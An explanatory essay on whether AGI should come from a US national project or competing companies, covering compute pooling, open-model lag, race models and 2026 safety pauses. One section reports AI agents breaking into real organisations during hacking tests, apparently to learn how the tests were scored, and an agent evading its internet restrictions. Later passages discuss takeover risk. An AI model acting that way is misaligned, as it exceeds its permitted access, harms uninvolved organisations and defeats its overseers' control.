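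Governments can move quickly when they believe the stakes are high enough. General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, and his team tested a bomb in July 1945. He had wartime powers and nearly unlimited funds. But no private company was already ahead of him, whereas a government AGI project would have to absorb several working laboratories without losing months to the reorganisation.

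A merged project would also pursue fewer independent ideas, which was Adam Thierer's main argument against state control. The history of language models gives this argument some support, because competing companies pursued important ideas that a single research director might have rejected. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, but OpenAI committed more heavily to scaling it up early on, though it was a much smaller company. OpenAI later introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and DeepSeek developed a cheaper way to train them.

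A central project can try several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project pursued plutonium and several ways of enriching uranium at the same time, because nobody knew which would succeed. An AGI project could fund rival teams and give each a share of the chips. It would also avoid some duplicated work, which matters because AI developers spend most of their compute on experiments rather than final training runs. But the same officials would choose all the teams, so an idea they thought hopeless would have no other source of funding.

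Pooling resources would probably help most if the path to AGI is already clear and mainly requires larger training runs. If developers still need a new idea as important as the transformer, several competing companies might well find it sooner than a single pooled project.

### Could volunteers train a frontier model over the internet?

Open communities could try to make up for their lack of data centres by combining computers in many places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from the largest cloud companies' practice of spreading one training run across several of their own sites. Those companies can connect their sites with dedicated cables, whereas a community has to use ordinary internet connections, which are much slower.

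In normal training, the chips each compute a small update to the model's weights after every batch of data, then share their updates before continuing. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that for a model the size of DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters), each exchange would take about eight days on a typical home connection, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

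Researchers have found ways for participants to exchange far less data. With a method called DiLoCo, each participant trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before they combine their changes. This cuts traffic by a factor of 500 and makes the model only slightly worse. Participants can also round the numbers they send, or send only the largest changes. However, DiLoCo becomes less efficient as more participants join. Going from one participant to eight wastes about a third of the compute, and a rough extrapolation suggests that a network of 10,000 would need six times as much compute as a single data centre for the same result.

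The largest models that developers had trained from scratch in this way by December 2025 were small. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters, a model from Pluralis Research had 8 billion, and Nous Research's Consilience had 40 billion. Each used at most about a thousandth of the compute of a frontier model such as xAI's Grok 4. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, INTELLECT-1 would score about 98, while the original 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 126. A network called Templar was training a 72-billion-parameter model at the time. Start-ups organise most of these runs, so even this method is only partly community work.

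Epoch AI thinks such runs could technically reach frontier scale, but doubts that anyone could gather enough computers. To see how large a network might become, it looked at Folding@home and the Bitcoin network. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. The Bitcoin network contains about $30 billion worth of equipment. Training networks of these sizes would be roughly 30 to 3,000 times as large as today's. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates to compare what they could do in one run with other models and with the national project.

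| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Real or hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | Real |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Real |
| A network the size of Folding@home, for 100 days | 2 × 10²⁵ | Hypothetical |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Real |
| A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin | 3 × 10²⁷ | Hypothetical |
| A US national project | 2 × 10²⁹ | Hypothetical |

Folding@home is a better guide than Bitcoin to what volunteers might do, because Bitcoin grew so large by paying the people who run its machines. A network the size of Folding@home could train a model on the scale of GPT-4, which came out in 2023. To grow as large as Bitcoin, a training network would have to pay its participants too, with money from investors or customers, which would make it more like a company.

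The computing power used to train models on computers connected over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, internet-trained models would catch up in about five and a half years, in 2031. But Epoch AI expects the faster growth to last only another three to six years, and concludes that internet-trained models won't catch up this decade.

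Communities can train larger models when someone lends them a supercomputer. A collaboration of more than a thousand researchers built the language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and released it in July 2022. It was about the same size as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had appeared two years earlier. Non-profits can also train models efficiently. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as much text. But an efficient small model is still far from the frontier, and the government that provides a public supercomputer can decide how much time communities get on it.

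### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models from companies are much closer to the frontier. Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index to measure how far the best open-weight model lagged behind the best model of any kind on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The lag averaged four months when the open model only had to reach the point where the earlier model was not significantly better, and six months when it had to score strictly higher. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier analysis found an average lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

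The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that tests may overstate the gap for Chinese models, because testers often run them through outside services to keep their questions private, and those services may make the models perform worse.

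In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks on their own. In one 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

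AISI considers the network attacks weaker evidence because it used only a few of them. It also warns that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. Later results suggest that open models did not catch up quickly. In October, the best open-weight model trailed by six to seven months on a different set of hacking tests, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation in which Moonshot's model beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models.

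An open model can also be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that in June the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index, the same as an OpenAI model 3.4 months older. Anthropic's best model already scored 60.

For many users, the difference between open and closed models no longer matters much. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that the latest open models can do many of the coding tasks that have made Anthropic so much money. The newsletter Interconnects agrees that open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, but predicts that they will stay in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

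### Why following closely doesn't mean being able to lead

Developers of open-weight models do well with little compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI considers three ways developers with a tenth of the compute could make up for the shortfall. They could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the leaders' outputs (distillation).

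Copying helps a developer follow the leader closely, but not overtake it. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. But even a developer who learns everything about a new model on the day it comes out needs perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader keeps improving during that time. Distillation may cut the compute a follower needs by several times, but it only works while somebody else has a better model to learn from.

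A developer could overtake the leaders only by inventing better methods faster than they do. A shortage of chips pushes researchers to be inventive, and DeepSeek has published several methods that save compute. But the leaders can run more experiments, pay more for talent, and read what open developers publish. Epoch AI concludes that a tenfold disadvantage is probably too large to overcome, though it doesn't rule out a surprise. The gap could widen if AI systems start to do much of the research, because the companies with the most chips could run the most AI researchers.

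The short lag is therefore partly due to the closed developers' spending. If closed developers stopped spending, open developers might soon catch up, but they would then have to pay for the expensive experiments themselves, and progress would probably slow. The measurements also mostly cover companies with hundreds or thousands of staff, so they are weak evidence of how a volunteer community would fare.

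### Is it good to be fast?

Reaching AGI early is useful only if it gives an advantage over rivals or brings people benefits sooner. If everyone speeds up together, AGI arrives sooner but nobody gains a lead. A medical breakthrough would come earlier, but so would any disaster, and governments and researchers would have less time to prepare for it.

A six-month lead over rivals, by contrast, would let a developer test a model for several months and still release it first. Other people can use the time too. AISI treats open models' lag in hacking skills as time for defenders to fix their systems with the best closed models before similar abilities become available to everyone.

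In October, Anthropic's best model was one point ahead of OpenAI's on Artificial Analysis' index, so a company that waited a few weeks could lose first place. A national project that merged the leading companies would end the race between them and keep most of the American lead over Chinese developers, which is probably several months. But Berg and Ho estimate that the merger would also bring larger models forward by a year or more. Aschenbrenner would probably accept that trade, but Barnett and Scher would not.

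In principle, a government could pool the chips and then train slowly, which would secure the lead without bringing AGI closer. But it would have to explain to a Congress that had funded a race to AGI why billions of dollars' worth of chips were sitting idle.

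## Do profit and competition lead companies to take more risk?

Profit and competition probably do lead companies to take more risk, and competition seems to matter more. A company that wants to make money has good reasons to avoid accidents, but they are weaker than society's reasons because other people would bear much of the damage. A close race weakens the company's reasons further. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a safety promise so as not to fall behind its rivals. But companies can resist this pressure. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models that they could have trained or sold.

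### Why a company may spend too little on safety

In most industries, a company has three outside reasons to make safe products. Customers may refuse to buy dangerous ones, courts may make the company pay for harm, and regulators may punish it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that these reasons appear to be weaker in AI.

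Part of the problem is a negative externality, which is harm to people who neither made nor bought the product. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars with a possible brake fault. A driver who worries about the brakes can buy a different car, but a pedestrian can't make that choice. Many victims of an AI accident would be in the pedestrian's position. If an AI system running a power grid failed, it would hurt everyone on the grid, including people who had never heard of the developer.

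Liability discourages excessive risk-taking only up to a point, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion builds a model with a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $200 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $10 billion, since the most they can lose is the company. If they could remove the risk by spending $50 billion, society would gain a great deal, but the owners would lose money. Insurance might not help much, because the claim could also be more than an insurer could pay.

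Customers would also struggle to punish a careless developer, because they can't tell how safe a model is. Passengers can't judge the software in an aircraft, and neural networks are hard even for specialists to interpret. Waiting to see which models cause accidents is a poor method if the first accident is a catastrophe. The developer may not know how safe its model is either, and an overconfident company will spend too little on safety even if it means well. Regulators also struggle to judge a model's safety. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can generally move to another country to escape strict rules, though moving was easier in 2019 than it is for a company with billions of dollars' worth of data centres.

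To examine a bad case, Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this is true. Founders, investors and staff also care about how their products affect people, and Askell and colleagues expect such motives to favour caution almost always. That may be too hopeful, because people who think a rival would build AGI carelessly or use it badly may hurry for unselfish reasons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a general pause in AI development partly for this kind of reason. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

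### How a race makes every team less careful

Suppose one company cuts its safety testing and gains a month on its rivals. They can then cut their own testing or fall behind. If they all cut testing, they end up in roughly the same order as before, but with more dangerous systems. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because every company would prefer that they all stay careful, but each has a reason to be less careful itself.

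Drug companies also want to be first to market, but they don't usually skip clinical trials. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation and liability in older industries are strong enough to set a minimum safety standard. On this view, competition is dangerous mainly where that standard is low.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI development as a race between teams. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

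A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D, the leader chooses this level of safety:

s = the smaller of 1 and D/e

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety.

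The numbers follow from how the runner-up would respond. Suppose enmity is 1, so the runner-up values the leader's success at zero, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The runner-up can make up the gap of 0.2 by choosing a safety level just under 0.3, which would give it almost a 30% chance of success. If it holds back, it gets nothing. It will therefore cut its precautions, so the leader has to cut its own first. The leader is secure only at a safety level of 0.2, where the runner-up would have to abandon safety completely just to draw level.

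With enmity of 0.5, the leader does not need to lower its safety level below 0.4, which gives it a 40% chance of success. The runner-up values that success half as much as its own, so it can expect a payoff of 0.2 if it lets the leader win. It would gain nothing by overtaking, because that would require a safety level below 0.2 and so leave it with less than a 20% chance of success.

In this model, a disaster harms the team that causes it as much as anyone else, yet the teams are still reckless. This danger is therefore separate from the externality, and making companies pay for all the damage they cause wouldn't remove it. The model also doesn't include profit, so the teams could equally be governments, and enmity may well be higher between hostile states than between companies in the same city. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung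 (2026) warn that a contest between the United States and China could start a race to the bottom on both safety practice and regulation. They think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the US should avoid provoking it into doing so. Merging American rivals into one project would end the race within the US but wouldn't end the contest with China.

### More teams, more information

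Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random. They compared three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or every team knows all of them. The table shows the results of their formulas when capability varies over the same range as safety, from 0 to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if nobody knows any capability | Disaster if each team knows its own | Disaster if all teams know everything |
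|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Danger rises with the number of teams in every column of the table. The reason is easiest to see when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety a little then raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the added risk matters to the team only if it wins, which is less likely with more rivals, so each team has less reason to avoid the cut.

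Extra teams can, however, make the race safer if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that situation, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

Information has a less intuitive effect. The teams are most careful when they don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. A leader who knows that a rival is close has to take risks to stay ahead. AI companies are closest to the teams in the last column of the table, because public tests rank their models within days of release. But the companies are less well informed than those teams, because they don't know how good their rivals' unreleased models are.

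The model is too simple for its percentages to serve as forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they gave all teams the same enmity, left out uncertainty about safety levels and modelled only the final outcome of the race, not its course over time. The model also has no customers, courts or regulators, and it allows only one race with one winner.

Its most doubtful assumption may be that precautions always slow development. Some safety work makes a model more useful, since customers want a system that does what they ask. Askell and colleagues also point out that the first company into a market often does worse than later ones, which can copy its research and learn from its mistakes. Companies would then have less reason to hurry. Developers of open-weight models trail the frontier by several months with much less compute, which suggests that being first in AI is a fairly short-lived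 advantage. Being first would matter far more if the first AGI could quickly improve itself and leave all the others behind.

### How competition can reward safety

A company that sells AI agents to banks has good reason to prevent those agents from hacking into other banks, because accidents can drive away customers, damage its reputation, and lead to lawsuits and stricter regulation. If buyers could measure safety as easily as speed or price, competition might push companies to make their products safer than the law requires.

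Rivals can also check one another's work. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results, although no law required it.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a company can deliberately start a "race to the top". He says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and customers and the media have had a similar effect. He is describing his own company's influence, and he gives no figures for it.

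There is at least one public example of an AI company promising to match a competitor's safety commitment. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a White House accord that recommended similar steps, so the government may deserve some of the credit for what the companies go on to do.

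Anthropic can do more to pull other companies towards safer practices if it is in the lead, but Amodei admits that a company that takes the lead also speeds up everyone else. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the benefit does not justify the acceleration. He points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place. He also thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence, which would mean that persuading everyone to copy them would not be enough.

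### AI agents that broke into real systems

In 2026, AI agents from four leading American developers broke into real organisations' systems, mostly during tests of the agents' hacking skills. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases.

| Developer | Date of disclosure | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers |
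| Anthropic | 30 July | Broke into three organisations, which Anthropic discovered when it reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | 5 August | Broke into another company during a test by the security firm Irregular |
| Google | 18 September | Broke into three companies in May, by guessing passwords or finding credentials in public |

In Meta's case, a wrong setting let the model reach the internet. The attack on Hugging Face was the most elaborate. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

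The cases fit the externality argument well. The organisations that were broken into had not agreed to take part in any test, and Hugging Face's staff had to investigate an attack by someone else's agents. Liability also works badly here, because victims may not know whom to blame. When AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research lab Transluce found that their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

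The cases are much weaker evidence that competition causes accidents. Nobody has shown that the engineers were rushing because of a rival, and a government laboratory could also get a setting wrong. The companies were running many of these tests to find out how dangerous their models were, which a reckless developer might not do. Still, four companies had the same kind of failure within a few months. They were giving hacking tasks to very capable agents before they had a reliable way to contain them. Building better containment first would have taken time, and a company in a close race has less time for that.

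Google's delay in disclosing its break-ins is more telling. Its agents broke into the three companies in May, but it disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal had made inquiries. A company that expects bad publicity and competes for customers has a clear reason to keep quiet. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face about a week after Hugging Face had detected it, so OpenAI may have had little choice.

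### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

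This is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because the new condition refers directly to rivals. It also closely resembles the race model, in which a leader is careful in proportion to its lead. Anthropic could reply, perhaps correctly, that stopping alone would let less careful companies take its place at the frontier without making the world safer, but any company in a race could make the same argument.

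A few months later Anthropic promised to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, called this a pledge the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would refuse. Conditional promises are still a sensible way to solve a collective action problem if the companies can check one another's conduct and somebody brings them together. At the time, the AI companies had neither a common standard nor an inspector.

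Askell and colleagues argue that companies are more likely to cooperate in this way if they trust one another, would gain a lot if they all cooperated and would lose a lot if none did. It also helps if a company loses little by being careful when others aren't, and gains little by cheating. A close race makes these last two conditions harder to meet, because even a short delay can change who is in front.

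### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI stopped work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. Axios reported on 18 August that, after the Hugging Face attack, the company had suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to release. The suspension lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

It paused work again in September, after an agent in training got around the restrictions on its internet access. This time the pause covered training, testing and most other work in which its most capable models used tools. On 28 September it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU reports that the company said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

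OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It is hard to tell from outside how much the pause hurt the company. The pauses delayed OpenAI's models, but the company remained competitive. It had begun to offer GPT-6 Astra to customers in early September, and has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Kan and colleagues ranked first in their tests.

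OpenAI's own accidents explain these decisions better than its rivals' conduct does, since rivals gave it a reason to keep going. OpenAI had agents that it couldn't reliably control, and another attack would have brought lawsuits, angry customers and probably stricter laws. Few businesses would want an agent that ignores its instructions, so GPT-6.1 Astra might have sold badly anyway. Commercial reasons for safety did have some effect, but mostly after an outside organisation had suffered the damage. It would be dangerous for a company that learns only from accidents to develop AGI, because the first serious accident could be irreversible.

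### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said that no accident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision.

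Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees from teams that train and run models to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

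Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make the next one more capable, though it can use it for safety and security research if it has judged internal use safe. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study a new model before it helps to build its successor. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that small-scale research continued during the pretraining delay, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January.

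Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up half its lead. But Anthropic invited METR's researchers to examine its internal data and interview its staff, and they estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic could lose six weeks and still make far more progress in a year than it did the year before.

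WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors didn't seem worried, but the rise doesn't prove that they welcomed the delay. Tech Trenches notes that MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares. Investors may also have known already, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

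Tech Trenches' more serious objection is that outsiders can't verify the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. The blog accepts that something was postponed, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. But it points out that Anthropic released the products it was selling as usual, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 coming out on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading.

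The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. Many methods that make a model easier to control also make it better at its work, so the company will often have a stake in that decision.

Anthropic may have delayed the training run partly to avoid looking hypocritical, since public pressure had grown after the break-ins and Amodei had called for a slower pace in September. It also had a selfish reason to improve its security, because its model weights are among its most valuable assets and a thief who copied them could compete with it at little cost. A company that cared only about profit might well have postponed a training run to protect them. Moving senior staff to alignment is better evidence of real caution, since much of the benefit goes to people who will never be Anthropic's customers.

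Anthropic's narrow lead in October probably made the decision easier. It had held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June, when Amodei thought it was several months ahead. According to Tech Trenches, he later wrote that this delay had probably used up a significant part of the lead. This pattern fits the race model, in which a company is more careful when it is ahead. The model gives less reason to expect Anthropic to wait if a rival overtakes it.

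### Why the companies are asking for common rules

*Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own statement within hours of Anthropic's. OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people but, unlike Anthropic, didn't announce that it would move staff to safety work. It argued that competition drives progress, gives people a choice and helps prevent concentration of power. It also said that it didn't know what standards its rivals applied, and asked for shared ones.

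OpenAI's request is compatible with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because that finding concerns information about how capable rivals are. A company that knows its competitors are careful has less reason to fear that its own caution will put it behind. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement. It might be safest for companies to know a lot about one another's precautions but little about one another's progress, though in practice an inspector who checks a model's safeguards will also learn how capable it is.

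Amodei wants a law that would apply to every developer at or near the frontier. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, and officials could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days, rather than Anthropic's 14, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. He would keep existing civil liability, so a company that followed the rules but was careless could still have to pay for the harm it caused.

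Such a law would make all American companies wait, so none would lose its place to another, which voluntary delays can't guarantee. The companies might also need the law because courts could treat a private agreement among competitors to delay their products as illegal collusion. But foreign developers could continue. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a 90-day wait could use up between a quarter and half of that lead if all progress stopped during it. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working without the newest model's help.

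### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies in its AI Safety Index. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, a D or worse. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe caused by losing control of very advanced AI.

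The low marks for catastrophic risk fit the externality argument, because that is where the harm to outsiders would be largest relative to the harm to the company. But the grades differ widely among American companies that compete for the same customers, staff and chips. Competitive pressure can't explain why Meta scored so much worse than Anthropic, so the people in charge must have considerable freedom to choose how careful to be.

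The grades are limited evidence, partly because the panel depends heavily on what companies publish or are willing to tell it. A careful company that publishes little could score badly. A company can also write an excellent policy and then change it. Anthropic shared the top grade in December 2025, and two months later it withdrew its promise to pause.

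## Would a government develop AGI more safely than companies?

A government could develop AGI more safely than competing companies, but there is little evidence that it would. It wouldn't need to make a profit, and it could end the race between American developers, which no company can do alone. But it might intensify the race with China, and governments have a poor safety record when they run dangerous programmes in secret and inspect themselves. In other hazardous industries, whether an independent regulator can shut a site down seems to matter more than who owns the site.

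### Why a state might be more careful

A company that delays a model loses revenue and may lose customers to a rival, while a government can use taxes to pay for an extra year of testing. A government also has more reason to prevent accidents, since many of the victims would be its own citizens. But it has less reason to prevent harm to people in other countries, whom a disaster could also hurt.

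If the US government ran all American AGI development, the project would have no domestic rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse considers this a key advantage, because the project could decide which test results require a pause without worrying that a less careful company would pull ahead. Even before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its policy let it lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

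A president could also stop a state project with one order, whereas stopping several companies would take a law or an agreement among them. But leaders don't always use that power when they have good reason to. The US started the Manhattan Project largely because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed, and the team tested its bomb two months after Germany had surrendered. A government has no shareholders, but it may still continue a project to win a war, impress voters or justify what it has already spent.

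### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024; updated March 2025) considers what would change if the US merged all Western AGI development into one project. The research organisation calls it a rough research note and is open about its uncertainty.

Forethought expects that merging Western AGI developers into a single project would reduce racing between them by less than it might seem, partly because teams inside the project might still race each other. Regulation could also slow separate companies down, and being safer sometimes helps a company compete, so a merger may not reduce racing much compared with having several well-regulated companies.

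A government project's effect on the race with China depends mainly on how far ahead the US is. A country with a long lead can slow down at the most dangerous stage, which Forethought places between human-level AI and superintelligence, while one with a short lead can't stop for long without losing it. Speeding up American development now could therefore reduce racing later, and pooling the companies' chips is an obvious way to do that.

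China's reaction could cancel this benefit. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the US is three years from AGI, China is nine months behind, and a merger would bring American AGI forward by a year. The table shows how the American lead would change with China's response.

| Situation | Months until American AGI | Months until Chinese AGI | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country merges its projects | 36 | 45 | 9 months |
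| The US merges, China continues as before | 24 | 45 | 21 months |
| The US merges, China speeds up by six months | 24 | 39 | 15 months |
| The US merges, China speeds up by a year | 24 | 33 | 9 months |

If the merger gained the US a year and China continued as before, the US could pause for a year of safety work and still finish nine months ahead, no later than it would have without the merger. But if China also gained a year, the US lead would be unchanged and everyone would have a year less to prepare.

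The merger might also gain the US less time than expected. Forethought thinks a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and perhaps less innovative. China might try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. And if the US had merged the projects to beat China, it might not use a longer lead to pause. Merging could also make the two countries more hostile to each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader's caution depends on its lead divided by enmity, so greater hostility would offset some of the benefit of a longer lead.

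The effect on security is unclear too. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection, but it would be a more valuable target and might attract serious attacks sooner. The government could also help protect several separate companies.

Forethought expects the greatest harm from a single AGI project to be the concentration of power. The project would have no Western competitors with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also be closer to the government and have less reason to sell its best models to others. Congress could require it to share access, but a later government could repeal that requirement, whereas companies share access because they need customers. Mainly because of this concentration of power, Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good. It also thinks the difference between a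 good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them.

### What that conclusion depends on

Forethought thinks a merged project would add too little safety to justify the extra concentration of power. It doesn't claim that such a project would be more careless than competing companies. Its conclusion depends mainly on three assumptions, about China, regulation and the size of the different risks.

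Forethought assumes that China would respond by speeding up. China has far fewer chips to pool, but the time saved by pooling depends mainly on how many times more compute the largest project gets. If China's chips are divided among its companies in roughly the same way as American ones, pooling them would bring its largest models forward by about as much. It is less clear whether China would want to pool them. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China hasn't yet decided to race, an American merger might persuade it to.

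Forethought also thinks that the US could regulate the worst effects of competition between companies. Little that happened in 2026 supports this. The White House accord recommended safety steps to the companies, and in November Amodei was still asking for a law that would make all of them wait. But if the government can't regulate AI companies well, it may not run its own project well either. Forethought acknowledges that how well either arrangement works depends heavily on the government's competence, so failed regulation is only weak evidence for a merger.

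The third assumption is about how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Suppose several competing projects carried a 10% risk of an AI takeover and a 5% risk of dictatorship. If merging them into one project cut the takeover risk by a fifth but raised the dictatorship risk to 8%, it would remove two percentage points of risk and add three, so it would do more harm than good. If the takeover risk were 40%, the same merger would remove eight points and add only three.

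People who think a takeover is likely don't necessarily favour a merger, though. Barnett and Scher think loss of control is the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, but they oppose a national project because they expect it to race. A merger reduces this risk only if the government uses its lead to slow down.

### Would rivals sabotage a state project?

A national project could also provoke an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any state that tries to dominate others through AI gives its rivals a reason to sabotage it. If the US lost control of its AI, China would be in danger, and if the US kept control, it might be able to overwhelm China. Either way, China would have a reason to stop the project before it succeeded.

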